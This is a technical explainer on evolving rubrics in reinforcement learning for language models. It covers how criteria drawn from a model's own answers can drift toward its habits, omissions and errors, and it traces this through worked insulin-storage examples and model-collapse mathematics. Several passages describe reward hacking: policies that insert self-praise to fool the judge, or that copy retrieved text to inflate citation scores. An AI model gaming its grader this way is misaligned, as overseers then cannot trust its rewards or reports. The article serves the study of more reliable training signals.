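# Self-referential drift when rubrics are derived from a model's own answers

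## How a model's own answers become the standard it is trained on

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no single correct answer. A judge, usually a second language model, scores each attempt against a list of written criteria, and the training algorithm then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Since 2025, several research groups have let a language model write part of that list during training by comparing answers that the model being trained has just produced. This fits the criteria to the model's current weaknesses, but it is also circular, because the model's answers are graded against criteria derived from its own answers. Over many rounds, the criteria may come to describe the model's usual answers more than they describe good ones.

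The problem arises in practice with deep research agents, which are language models that plan, search the web or the scientific literature repeatedly, and write a long report with citations. A program can check a short factual answer against a stored one, but a report has no answer key. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter agent to write such reports, and they give two reasons why grading them is hard. First, people who ask research questions rarely spell out everything a good answer needs, so a short fixed list of criteria will miss some of it. Second, a grader often needs facts that are newer or more specialised than anything it learned in training.

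### The rubric score

The policy is the language model being trained. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, including its searches and final answer. A rubric is a list of weighted, plain-language criteria for scoring answers to one question. The rubric generator is the model that writes the criteria, and the judge is the model that checks whether an answer meets each one.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of rubrics with language models and sorts them by what their criteria are based on: the requirements of the task, outside knowledge such as statutes or professional guidelines, or the model's existing outputs and behaviour. Criteria that a generator draws from a policy's rollouts belong to the third group, and according to the survey, the validity of criteria in that group depends on external observation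 or verification.

Shao and colleagues compute the score of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,J(r_k,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where $r_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ its weight, and $J(r_k,y)$ the judge's verdict: 0, 0.5 or 1. Criteria that describe faults carry negative weights. They lower the top of the fraction and do not enter the bottom, so an answer that earns every positive criterion and commits no fault scores exactly 1. Take a rubric with weights of 5, 3 and −2. An answer that fully meets the criterion worth 5, half meets the one worth 3 and commits the fault scores (5 + 1.5 − 2) / 8, or about 0.56.

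For this score, the judge receives the question, the final answer and a single criterion, but not the documents that the policy found. The criterion must therefore state any fact the judge checks, unless the judge already has that knowledge, so the writer of the criteria determines most of what the reward can measure.

### Why only differences teach

The six methods compared below all turn scores into learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm compares the scores $R_1,\dots,R_G$ within that group. Each rollout receives an "advantage":

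$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes a rollout's text more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. The algorithm also limits how much each update can change the policy, and some versions penalize divergence from the starting model.

When the rubric score is the whole reward, a criterion that every rollout meets or every rollout fails has no effect on the update, however much it matters to a reader. For example, if four rollouts score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Adding a criterion that none of them meets shrinks every score by the same factor, which leaves the advantages unchanged. The advantages also stay the same if all four meet the new criterion, because every score shrinks by the same factor and rises by the same amount.

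*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. If the policy's probabilities over the sampled answers are shares $\alpha_i$ that sum to one, the expected score is $\sum_i \alpha_i E(y_i)$. Shifting a small amount of probability from answer $j$ to answer $i$ changes this sum at a rate of $E(y_i)-E(y_j)$, so the only incentive to prefer one answer to the other is the gap between their scores. As a policy improves, its answers to a question become more alike in quality, broad criteria such as clarity stop separating them, and the incentive shrinks.

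Designers value discriminative criteria, which some rollouts in the current group meet and others do not. A criterion that every current rollout meets is saturated. In an evolving rubric, criteria are added and removed during training in response to the rollouts, so that discriminative ones do not run out.

### The training loop in DR Tulu

Shao and colleagues call their version Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics. Before training begins, the system uses each training question as a search query and gives the top ten results to a language model, which writes an initial set of criteria. The instructions require at least five elements critical to the answer, each combining several testable requirements and tied to a retrieved passage. These persistent criteria apply throughout the run. About 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 training questions came from an earlier dataset, and the researchers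 used that dataset's rubrics for them instead.

Training then proceeds in steps of 32 questions, with eight rollouts per question. For each question, the rubric generator, GPT-4.1, receives the question, the eight rollouts with their search results, and the criteria already in use. It returns new positive and negative criteria. Positive criteria capture strengths or relevant knowledge in the rollouts that the rubric does not yet cover. Negative criteria describe bad behaviour, such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise the citation precision score. Its instructions are to write one to five criteria in all, each of which must distinguish between the responses supplied, and to return an empty list rather than redundant criteria.

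The new criteria immediately join the active list for that question. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges all eight rollouts against the persistent and active criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy. The judge therefore grades the rollouts partly on criteria that the generator drew from those same rollouts.

To prune the criteria, the system then computes the standard deviation of each active criterion's scores across the eight rollouts. It deletes criteria whose scores do not vary and keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those with the highest standard deviations. Persistent criteria are exempt from this pruning. The standard deviation is highest when half the rollouts get full marks and half get zero.

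The final run took 4,000 steps, or 14.5 passes over the training questions. Each question came up about once every 275 steps, so the criteria kept from its last appearance were applied to a somewhat different policy. Alongside the rubric score, the researchers used three auxiliary rewards that did not depend on the rubric: one for correct format, one for searching (up to three searches), and one for citations that support their claims.

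### Why let the criteria change

The case for evolving criteria starts from the failures of fixed ones. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers that mention this both get full marks, although one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. They also cite earlier work in which policies learned to mislead the judge by inserting phrases that praised the relevance of their own advice, a tactic that someone writing criteria in advance is unlikely to anticipate.

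Shao and colleagues made a similar point with a deliberately simple experiment. They trained a model on one request, for a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation (the technique of having a model look up documents before it answers). The only starting criterion was that the response should mention the first paper that proposed the technique. Some rollouts contained Python code, a known quirk of the base model, which the starting rubric did not penalize. In a parallel run with evolving rubrics, the generator added negative criteria about the code, and the code became rarer.

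The researchers also argue that a model that writes criteria without searching can draw only on what it remembers. In DR Tulu, the generator has what they call privileged information because it can compare eight independent answers and read what all eight searches found, while the policy sees only its own answer and search results when writing each one. If one of the eight rollouts finds an important source, a criterion can require later rollouts to use it.

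The retrieved documents help by serving as an external anchor, meaning information in the reward that does not come from the policy's outputs. This advantage is limited because the policy generated the queries. If no rollout searches for a body of evidence, the generator can use it only if the initial search found it or it is already part of the generator's knowledge. The initial search uses the question verbatim and does not depend on the policy, so the persistent criteria are the more independent part of the rubric.

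### How closed the loop is in six methods

DR Tulu is towards the open end of a range. Rezaei and colleagues start from rubrics written by human annotators, which average 10 criteria per question in their general dataset and 18 in their expert one. At each step, an extractor model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and adds about eight criteria. Its instructions are unusually explicit that every new criterion must rest on something in one of the two answers, and not on the extractor's own knowledge. Requirements absent from the answers can therefore enter only through the human rubric.

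DynamicRubric, by contrast, trains the rubric generator itself. The generator is rewarded partly for writing criteria that distinguish between the policy's current answers. The rest of the reward uses a public dataset with seven ranked responses to each prompt. The generator writes its criteria after seeing only the policy's answers, and its reward is higher if those criteria also put the seven outside responses in the right order. This second part was added because the first part alone would be just as high if every verdict were reversed.

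Three methods from 2026 use a model from the policy's own family to write the criteria. In *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a single policy writes both the answers and the criteria. An earlier version of the policy, frozen so that it no longer trains, screens each criterion for validity, and a much larger model from another developer grades the answers. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) also uses one model for both jobs. The model sees only the question when it writes a rubric, so the policy's answers influence the criteria only through training, where the model learns to write rubrics that favour one of the policy's own outputs over another. One of the three ways of building these pairs of outputs treats the later answer as better, on the assumption that the policy has improved.

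The tightest loop is in *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model on a fixed set of test questions with no reference answers, human feedback or stronger judge. The current rubric sorts rollouts into good, normal and bad archives, and the criteria that reproduce this order form the next rubric.

| Method | Who writes the criteria | Who judges the answers | What stays frozen | What enters from outside |
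|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues | GPT-4.1, from groups of eight rollouts | GPT-4.1-mini | Generator and judge; persistent criteria | Retrieved documents; criteria from an initial search; two separate models |
| OnlineRubrics, Rezaei and colleagues | Humans at the start, then o3-mini from pairs of answers | GPT-4.1-mini | Extractor and judge; human criteria | Human-written rubrics; two separate models |
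| *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* | A trained generator that starts from the same base model as the policy | A frozen verifier | Verifier | Ranked responses from a public dataset |
| EvoRubric, Guan and colleagues | The policy, on top of base criteria from its untrained version | GPT-OSS-120B | Judge; base criteria; a copy of the initial policy that screens criteria | Verdicts of a larger model from another family |
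| EvoLM, Li and colleagues | The policy, in a second role | Qwen3-1.7B | Judge | Questions, and a small judge from the policy's own family |
| SERPO, Wang and colleagues | A copy of the initial policy | A copy of the initial policy | Generator and judge | Questions only |

A frozen copy doesn't change with the policy, which gives some protection, but it keeps whatever misconceptions the policy had at the start, so the "frozen" column doesn't measure independence. A strong outside judge also can't supply what a rubric lacks. In EvoRubric, GPT-OSS-120B uses its own knowledge to judge whether an answer meets a criterion, and its scores help determine which proposed criteria are kept, but it writes no criteria itself.

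Researchers disagree about whether it is progress for a model to generate the standards it is trained on. Chen and colleagues describe a shift from externally imposed rubrics to ones that agents generate for themselves, and they treat this shift as a driver of self-improvement. Shao and colleagues are warier. They object to methods that compare rollouts without any search, arguing that these only reshape behaviour around what the model already knows.

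### Self-referential drift and its three forms

Self-referential drift is a cumulative shift of the reward towards the policy's own habits, omissions or errors, without a matching gain in quality. The last condition is essential because criteria taken from a model's answers can be good, as a published case from Guan and colleagues shows. A diabetic patient asks how to store insulin. The base rubric covers refrigeration, a general limit of 28 days at room temperature, freezing and sunlight. One rollout adds that a particular long-acting insulin keeps for 56 days, and that cloudy insulins should be rolled gently and never shaken. The generator improved the rubric by turning these remarks into new criteria worth seven and six points. But the same process would turn worse material into criteria just as easily, and it is useful to distinguish three kinds of such material.

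In style drift, the reward comes to favour the policy's own phrasing, layout or length. Guan and colleagues instruct their screening model to reject criteria that require a format with no bearing on clinical accuracy, such as a table, and criteria that reward long answers without adding clinical value. If most of a policy's better answers happen to use tables, a generator looking for differences between good and bad answers may well write a criterion that rewards them.

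A blind spot is something a good answer needs that neither the rollouts nor the rubric contains. For example, if none of the rollouts includes advice on what to do with insulin that has accidentally frozen, a generator that writes criteria from differences between answers has no basis for writing that criterion. Wang and colleagues raise this problem with an older technique, in which a model's own answers are put to a majority vote. Several medical answers may agree on what to do and all leave out the same contraindication, and the vote then rewards the shared omission. Rezaei and colleagues formalize the problem by dividing the true criteria for a question into those in the rubric and those missing from it. They prove that the error in the training gradient is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. New criteria reduce that bound only if they belong to the true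 set, so adding criteria on matters that the policy already covers and no reader cares about does not reduce it.

Drift in errors occurs when a policy's factual error becomes a rubric requirement. If the rollout in the insulin case had given the wrong number of days and the generator had accepted it, the rubric would have awarded seven points for the mistake and withheld them from answers with the correct number. The judge, which in DR Tulu works from the question, the answer and the wording of the criterion, might not catch the error. For this reason, Guan and colleagues use a screening model to check for conflicts with medical guidelines, but the screener is a copy of the initial policy and may make the same error.

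The three forms differ in how easy they are to find. An expert who reads the rubric can notice a criterion about tables or a wrong number, but a blind spot doesn't appear in the text. EvoRubric's screening instructions list six faults, including duplication, triviality and unmeasurable criteria. Omission is not among them, because a reviewer who examines one criterion at a time cannot see what the whole list lacks.

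### Two neighbouring problems

Drift differs from reward hacking, though the two are easy to confuse. In reward hacking, the rubric stays fixed and the policy finds a shortcut to satisfy it, as with the self-praise that fooled the judge. Revising the rubric is a sensible response to reward hacking, but in drift the revisions are what move the standard. A training run can suffer from both problems, and they share a weakness in timing. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that dynamic rubrics adapt only to behaviour the policy has already produced, so a new trick earns reward until it appears in a rollout and a generator recognises it.

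Saturation, however, is often harmless. *RARE* (2026) tracked a rubric's initial criteria and counted how many had, at least once, been fully satisfied by all eight responses the policy wrote for a task. The share rose more steeply later in training. This is roughly what happens when training succeeds, because the policy learns to meet the early criteria and the rubric moves on to finer points. A changing or even shrinking list of criteria is therefore not by itself a sign of drift. Guan and colleagues note that a valid criterion can become uninformative because every response satisfies it, while a criterion that still separates responses can rest on an unjustified requirement.

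### What would count as evidence

If drift occurred, the reward would rise, or the criteria would narrow to fewer kinds of merit, while an independent measure of quality failed to improve. Both parts of this pattern need careful interpretation.

A rising reward is hard to interpret when the rubric evolves, because a score of 0.7 late in training refers to a different list of criteria from a score of 0.7 at the start. Removing saturated criteria lowers the average and adding easy ones raises it, regardless of the quality of the answers. Scores on a fixed list avoid this problem, so Guan and colleagues plot their learning curves against the fixed base criteria. However, in their main runs a version of the policy wrote those criteria too, so a blind spot present from the start would not appear on the curve.

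An independent measure is one that the training loop did not shape, such as ratings from experts who compare reports without knowing which system wrote them, or rubrics that people wrote for a separate benchmark. A judge from a different model family gives weaker evidence, but it is still better than the training judge, whose particular preferences the policy may have learned. If scores on an independent measure stop rising, that is not necessarily because of the criteria, since a small model can reach the limit of its ability. To separate these explanations, researchers can compare the run with a second one that has the same starting policy, questions and judge but takes its criteria from somewhere other than the policy's answers. If the second run keeps improving on the independent measure after the first has stopped, the source of the criteria is the likely cause.

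The three forms also call for different tests. To test for style, evaluators can rewrite answers without changing their content and see whether the score gap between the two versions widens over training. To test for errors, specialists can check the criteria at several points in the run and count the false ones. To test for blind spots, someone has to list what a good answer should contain without looking at any rollout, then check how much of that list ever appears in the rubric.

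## What the rules for keeping criteria can and cannot detect

After the judge scores a group of rollouts, a selection rule works only from a grid of verdicts, with a row for each criterion and a column for each rollout. One can therefore calculate from the grid which criteria a rule will keep, without first training a model with it.

### Eight reports and three criteria

Suppose a policy writes eight reports on how to store insulin. One warns that insulin left in a hot car can lose its strength, which patients need to know. Four end with a summary table, which the policy tends to include although it adds nothing to the advice. None says that frozen insulin must be thrown away, even after it thaws. The rubric has one criterion for each of these three points, and the judge gives each report either full marks or zero on each criterion.

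If a share $p$ of the reports meets a criterion, the variance of its scores is $p(1-p)$ and the standard deviation is the square root of that.

| Criterion | Reports that meet it | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about hot cars | 1 of 8 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Ends with a summary table | 4 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Says to discard frozen insulin | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The pruning rule that Shao and colleagues use in DR Tulu keeps the five criteria whose scores have the highest standard deviation. Here it ranks the summary table first and the warning second, and it deletes the criterion about frozen insulin because its scores do not vary. But any criterion that two to six reports meet has a standard deviation of at least 0.43, which is higher than the warning's, so the rule would delete the warning if there were five such criteria.

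Losing that criterion can lead training to discourage the warning. Suppose the report with the warning has no table, and the warning and table criteria carry equal weight. With both criteria, the warning report and the four reports with tables score 0.5 each and the other three score 0, which gives advantages of 0.77 and −1.29. With only the table criterion, the four reports with tables get an advantage of 1 and the other four, including the warning report, get −1, so training makes the one report with the needed warning less likely.

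The ranking is meant to limit the amount of judging, and a longer list would keep the warning criterion. EvoRubric avoids the problem by using a threshold instead of a ranking. It treats any criterion with a standard deviation above zero as discriminative, so the warning and table criteria count equally.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines discriminative power as how well a rubric distinguishes high-quality responses from low-quality ones. It treats coverage, meaning how many of the relevant dimensions of quality a rubric captures, as a separate property. Standard deviation measures how much scores differ but doesn't show which responses are better, so it is an incomplete measure of discriminative power and does not measure coverage at all.

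### Facts that appear rarely or never

A fact can be missing from all eight reports even if the policy can produce it. If it appears in 5% of the policy's reports on a question, the chance that a group of eight lacks it is $0.95^8$, or about 66%. Doubling the group to 16 lowers this to 44%, and a 90% chance of seeing the fact at least once requires 45 rollouts. If the 5% is an average over questions with different rates, even more groups lack the fact. For example, with a rate of 10% on half the questions and zero on the rest, 72% of groups of eight lack it.

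Repeated visits to a question make a rare fact more likely to appear at least once. DR Tulu's 14.5 passes over its questions produce 116 rollouts per question. A fact with a steady 5% rate has only a 0.3% chance of never appearing in that many, but at a 1% rate the chance is 31%. Even after the generator has written a criterion for the fact, the rule deletes it if no report at the next visit contains the fact, and if the rate is still 5%, there is again a 66% chance of that.

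Deleting a criterion that no report meets does not change what the policy learns at that step under the usual weighted score, but the criterion would have mattered later. Suppose one report in eight eventually includes the missing fact, and no other criterion separates the reports. If the criterion is still in the rubric, that report gets an advantage of 2.65. If the rule has deleted it, the report is rewarded for the fact only if the generator identifies it again among all the other differences between eight long reports.

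*RARE* therefore can replace a criterion only when every response gets full marks on it. It keeps criteria with uniformly low scores because they may point to a requirement that the policy has yet to meet. EvoRubric's memory similarly leaves unanimous criteria out of the current score but retires them only when every response shows the desired behaviour. An unmet criterion can still drop out, because the memory holds ten entries and discards the oldest when it fills up. Neither rule can retain a criterion that was never written. GPT-5.4 writes RARE's starting rubrics from scripts sampled from the initial policy, so a requirement missing from those scripts may also be missing from the rubric.

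Keeping unmet criteria seems to carry little risk of depriving the policy of signal. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) examined cases in which a rubric no longer separated the policy's responses. This almost always happened because every response met every criterion, and almost never because the rubric rejected everything. Removing only the satisfied criteria would therefore address most of the lost signal. The finding does not show whether the responses were complete, because they were not checked against requirements missing from the rubric.

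Two techniques can make use of a criterion that no response meets, provided the criterion has been kept. In a variant of *RARE* that uses one rubric for many questions, the generator rewrites overly difficult criteria as observable prerequisites, so that some responses can begin to meet them. *EvoRubrics* (2026), a different method from EvoRubric, describes an earlier system called RuscaRL that places criteria in the policy's prompt and varies how many each rollout sees. If three of eight rollouts are told to cover frozen insulin, those three will probably do so, and the criterion starts to distinguish between rollouts.

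The claim that unanimous criteria carry no signal also depends on how the scores are combined. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces the weighted sum with a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers and the properties of each question. In the model's usual logistic form, failing a hard question lowers a high estimate more than a low one. A criterion that two responses both fail can therefore move their estimates closer together or further apart. This changes the size of the rewards, but it can't show which response came nearer to a fact that both omit.

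Finding an omission requires looking for it directly. *Rubricon* (2026) uses a procedure called completeness probing to do this. A model writes a response designed to satisfy the current rubric, a reviewer lists what that response still lacks, and another model turns the valid omissions into criteria. The instructions warn against adding steps that matter only to the sample response's approach. In the insulin case, a report could satisfy all the existing criteria and the reviewer could still point out that it doesn't mention freezing. The procedure depends on the reviewer's knowledge rather than on differences between rollouts.

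### Why separation has no direction

DynamicRubric trains its rubric generator partly on how well the criteria split the current responses. If $\bar v_m$ is the share of responses that meet criterion $m$, and $w_m$ is the weight that the generator gives it, the separation reward is

$$R_{\text{disc}}=\frac{\sum_m w_m\,\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

This is the weighted average of the variances in the table above. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when every criterion splits the group in half.

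*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* points out that reversing every verdict leaves this reward unchanged, because the share $\bar v$ becomes $1-\bar v$ and the product of the two stays the same. The generator therefore gets the same reward for "ends with a summary table" as for "does not end with a summary table". But the reversal also flips the response scores, so a response that scored 0.8 now scores 0.2, and the policy would learn to prefer what it should avoid. The paper concludes that separation alone can reward superficial splits, and its method adds ranked responses from outside to establish which direction is better.

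Because the reward is an average, it also discourages complete rubrics. A rubric with only the table criterion gets a reward of 0.25. Adding the hot-car warning at equal weight lowers the reward to 0.18, and adding the criterion about frozen insulin as well lowers it to 0.12. A generator trained on this reward alone would get the highest reward by leaving out both pieces of medical advice.

In practice, the generator decides whether a difference between answers is a merit or a fault, and words the criterion accordingly. This judgment is the main defence of systems like DR Tulu. GPT-4.1 has considerable medical knowledge and access to what all eight searches retrieved, so it may never propose a summary table as a merit. The selection rule then works on a list that a competent model has already written.

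That defence holds for writing criteria but is weaker for keeping them. Suppose one of the searches retrieved a leaflet about frozen insulin and none of the reports used it. GPT-4.1 could write a criterion from the leaflet, although its instructions ask for criteria that distinguish between the reports. All eight reports would then score zero on it, and the rule would delete it at the end of the same step. A criterion based on a retrieved fact can stay in the evolving part of the rubric only if the reports' scores on it differ. The persistent criteria from the initial search are exempt from this rule, so they are the safer place for facts that the policy tends to leave out.

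Negative criteria partly address the worry about bad habits. If the generator writes a criterion that penalises the table as padding, that criterion also has a standard deviation of 0.50 and goes to the top of the list. *RARE* also argues for negative criteria on the grounds that penalising a specific flaw leaves the policy free to fix it in any valid way, whereas rewarding a specific quality may steer all responses towards the same solution.

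If all eight reports share a fault, a penalty for it has a standard deviation of zero, so DR Tulu deletes the penalty, while EvoRubric can keep it in memory until every response avoids the fault. Negative criteria also handle omissions poorly. EvoRubric's prompt forbids negative criteria of the form "Fails to do X" and says they should describe active failures, such as dangerous advice. Positive criteria should describe a strength found in the better responses. If no response mentions frozen insulin, neither kind of criterion can cover the omission.

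### SERPO: agreement with the current order

SERPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, gets its direction from the rubric already in use. At each visit to a question, the policy writes eight answers and a frozen judge scores them against the current criteria. The system then picks three answers with scores $s_G \ge s_N \ge s_B$ that maximise

$$(s_G-s_N)(s_N-s_B)(s_G-s_B)$$

This favours a wide gap between the best and worst answers, with the third about halfway between them. The three answers go into archives labelled Good, Normal and Bad, which hold the selections from the last three visits. At every third visit, a frozen generator reads the archived answers and proposes up to five criteria to explain why the stronger ones beat the weaker ones.

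The system then computes each criterion's utility by multiplying its variance across the archives (rescaled so that the maximum is 1) by its agreement with the Good–Normal–Bad order. To compute agreement, it compares pairs of answers from different archives, subtracts the number of pairs the criterion orders wrongly from the number it orders correctly, and divides by the total number of pairs. It sets negative results to zero.

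Suppose there is one archived answer of each kind and only one of the three contains the hot-car warning. If the Good answer contains it, the warning criterion orders two pairs correctly and ties on the third, for an agreement of 2/3 and a utility of 0.59. If the Bad answer contains it, the criterion orders two pairs incorrectly and its utility is zero. The criterion has the same variance in both cases, but its utility depends on how the old rubric scored the rest of the answer.

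The rule can catch a single criterion that points the wrong way if the rest of the rubric is sound. A criterion that rewards dangerous advice, for instance, will tend to favour the Bad answers and get a utility of zero. But if every criterion is reversed, the ranking of the answers reverses too, so Good and Bad swap and the criteria agree with one another as well as before. SERPO can therefore detect a criterion that conflicts with the current rubric, but not an error that the whole rubric shares. For example, if the initial criteria favour summary tables, answers with tables fill the Good archive, and any new criterion that correlates with tables looks useful.

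The system deletes criteria more slowly than DR Tulu does. When the pool has at least four criteria, it removes one only after that criterion has ranked in roughly the lowest quarter by utility for three consecutive rounds. This gives a rare but important criterion more time before removal, but its influence shrinks much sooner because utility also sets its weight, down to a floor of 0.01. Only three of the eight answers enter the archives at each visit, so the answer with the warning may not be among them.

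When the pool of 15 criteria is full, SERPO tests each new criterion on a bank of 12 stored responses. Its only check aimed at style is a cap on the correlation between the criterion's scores and response length, which the published settings put at 0.75. This would stop a criterion that is little more than a preference for long answers. The settings also require between 3% and 97% of responses to trigger a criterion, which excludes any criterion that none of the 12 meets.

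The scoring scale comes partly from the policy's own answers. When the Good and Bad archives differ enough on a criterion, SERPO rescales its scores so that the Bad average becomes 0 and the Good average becomes 1, and it clips anything outside that range. If the archived Good answers average 0.6 on a criterion, new answers scoring 0.6 and 0.95 both get full marks. The Good average can rise as new answers enter the archive, but at any given step an answer gains nothing on that criterion by exceeding it.

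### EvoLM: later answers as better answers

Li and colleagues use time to supply the direction in EvoLM. To train the rubric generator, they pair a current answer $a^+$ with one that the policy wrote between 20 and 100 steps earlier, $a^-$, and treat the current one as better. A frozen judge scores both answers with the generator's rubric $r$, and the reward is

$$R=0.7\,\big(J(a^+)-J(a^-)\big)+0.3\,F(r)$$

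where $F(r)$ is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 if not.

This rule reinforces trends already present in the policy's answers. Suppose the earlier answer has the hot-car warning and no table, while the later one has a table but no warning. A well-formatted rubric receives 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 if its only criterion is a table, and −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4 if its only criterion is the warning. The generator learns to write criteria that require tables, the next phase of policy training rewards tables, and later answers contain more of them. The assumption that the policy has improved is least reliable when the reward has already started to drift, because the same rubrics drive the changes that the rule counts as improvement.

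The rule doesn't support a constant habit in this way. If both answers have a table, the table criterion adds nothing to the margin. The rule also works against criteria that favour a fault the policy no longer has. It can't detect an omission that both answers share, and it discourages criteria that ask about one. The weights in an EvoLM rubric must add up to about 1, so giving weight to a shared omission, such as frozen insulin, leaves less for criteria that separate the two answers.

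Factual errors can pass the rules in the same way. One model writes both the answers and the rubrics, so if it learns a wrong storage time, the later answer may include it and the rubric may require it. The margin is then large as long as the earlier answer gave a different figure, even a correct one.

Li and colleagues also build pairs in two other ways, with different weaknesses. In one, the policy infers a question from its own answer, then answers that question instead. The original answer counts as better. A rubric can produce a margin between the two answers by checking relevance to the real question, so a generic preference for tables is unlikely to help. However, the original counts as better even if it is wrong or incomplete.

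In the other, the policy answers once after reading a rubric and once without it, and the answer written with the rubric counts as better. If the rubric requires a table, that answer will have one, and another rubric that requires tables will score it higher. The rule can therefore confirm whatever the generator already tends to put in rubrics, and it mainly rejects criteria that the policy can't act on. However, it can also keep useful criteria that the policy rarely meets unprompted. For example, the generator might write a criterion that the answer must say to discard frozen insulin, which the policy rarely mentions. Reading that criterion could lead the policy to include the advice, and the criterion would then earn a margin that no comparison of ordinary rollouts would have given it.

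It is unclear how much each kind of pair contributed to the main results. The paper's text describes all three kinds as active by default, but its ablation summary marks the comparison over time alone as the main configuration.

### EvoRubric: agreement among rubric sets

EvoRubric selects criteria partly by how well they agree with other criteria from the same policy. For each question, the policy writes four sets of criteria after reading the same eight responses. Each set that passes the validity screen is used to score all eight responses, and the system correlates those scores with the average of the other sets' scores. A high correlation raises the generator's reward. A set must also have a correlation above 0.2 to count towards the policy's reward at that step, and only the set with the highest correlation can add criteria to the memory that later visits use.

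In a version of the eight-report insulin example where each set has one criterion, three sets reward the summary table and one rewards the hot-car warning. The report with the warning has no table. Each table set has a correlation of 0.94 with its peers. The warning set has a correlation of −0.38, so it affects neither the current reward nor the memory. If the report with the warning had also ended with a table, the correlation would have been +0.38 and the warning set would have counted towards the current reward, but the place in memory would still have gone to a table set.

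The validity screen might reject all three table sets as irrelevant formatting, which would keep the habit out of the rubric. The warning would still be left out, because there would be no other sets to compare the remaining set with. Under the published rules, its agreement is then zero, which is below the threshold.

Agreement among rubrics is still a less crude test than agreement among answers, because it can reward a point that few answers make if the generator reliably includes that point in its rubrics. Wang and colleagues built a comparison method that rewards claims found in at least half of 16 answers, so a warning in one answer out of eight would normally earn nothing. In EvoRubric, if three of the four rubric sets had included the warning, each of the three would have had a correlation of 0.71, even though only one report contained it.

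The vote catches accidental errors. If one set reflects a misreading of a response or rewards the wrong side of a distinction, its scores will usually disagree with the others and the system will ignore it. If each set independently had a 20% chance of rewarding the wrong thing, at least three of the four would go wrong together only 2.7% of the time.

However, the four sets are not independent. They come from the same weights, prompt and eight responses, and differ only through random sampling. If the policy consistently favours tables or consistently gets storage times wrong, all four sets are likely to reflect this, and the chance of a wrong majority rises from 2.7% towards 20%. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that "consensus itself does not establish correctness" and rely on the screen to judge validity, but the screen may share any error that predates training.

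## What the mathematics of self-training implies for rubrics

A selection rule acts on one round of rollouts, but drift builds up over many rounds, each starting from the policy the last one produced. Mathematicians have studied a simpler loop of this kind, in which each generative model learns from the output of the one before it.

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation's outputs pollute the training data of the next. The models first lose the rare cases, then converge to a distribution that has little in common with the original and often varies much less. Finite samples are enough to cause this, though imperfect models and imperfect training can make it worse.

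The Gaussian case shows why. Draw $n$ numbers from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw $n$ numbers from that one, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is on average too small by a factor of $(n-1)/n$, because the sampled numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. After $t$ generations the expected variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2$$

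With $n=100$, each generation loses 1% of the variance, and about 37% remains after 100 generations.

The variance still collapses when its estimate is corrected for bias. Shumailov and colleagues prove their theorem for the unbiased estimator, which divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) point out in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the expected variance then stays constant from one generation to the next. The variance of each individual run still goes to zero with probability one. The average stays constant because a few runs with very large variance offset the shrinkage in the typical run. With $n=100$, the typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations. The time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to $n$, so large samples delay it considerably.

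Self-training can also be modeled with separate items, such as words, instead of numbers, which is closer to the case of facts in a report. If a word is missing from one generation's sample, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can't return. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that occurs once in a large original dataset has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, and a word that occurs ten times has about an 82% chance. If there are only two alternatives, one eventually replaces the other, and each one's chance of doing so equals its original share, because resampling itself doesn't favor the majority. For example, a style that starts at 55% would take over in 55% of runs.

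### What retained data does

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model over several generations, each trained on text from the previous one. When they kept none of the original text, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on real text rose by 20 to 28 points from 34. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original text at each generation, the damage was minor.

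Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, explain this kind of protection with linear regression. If each generation's data replace the last, the test error after $n$ generations is $n$ times the error of the first model. If the original data stay and each synthetic batch joins them, the error is instead multiplied by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\le\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

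The $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the accumulated data, so its noise contributes to the squared error in proportion to $1/i^2$. After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the error by 100 and accumulation has multiplied it by 1.63. Dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference, because in a control where the dataset grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's outputs, the error still grew without limit, though only logarithmically.

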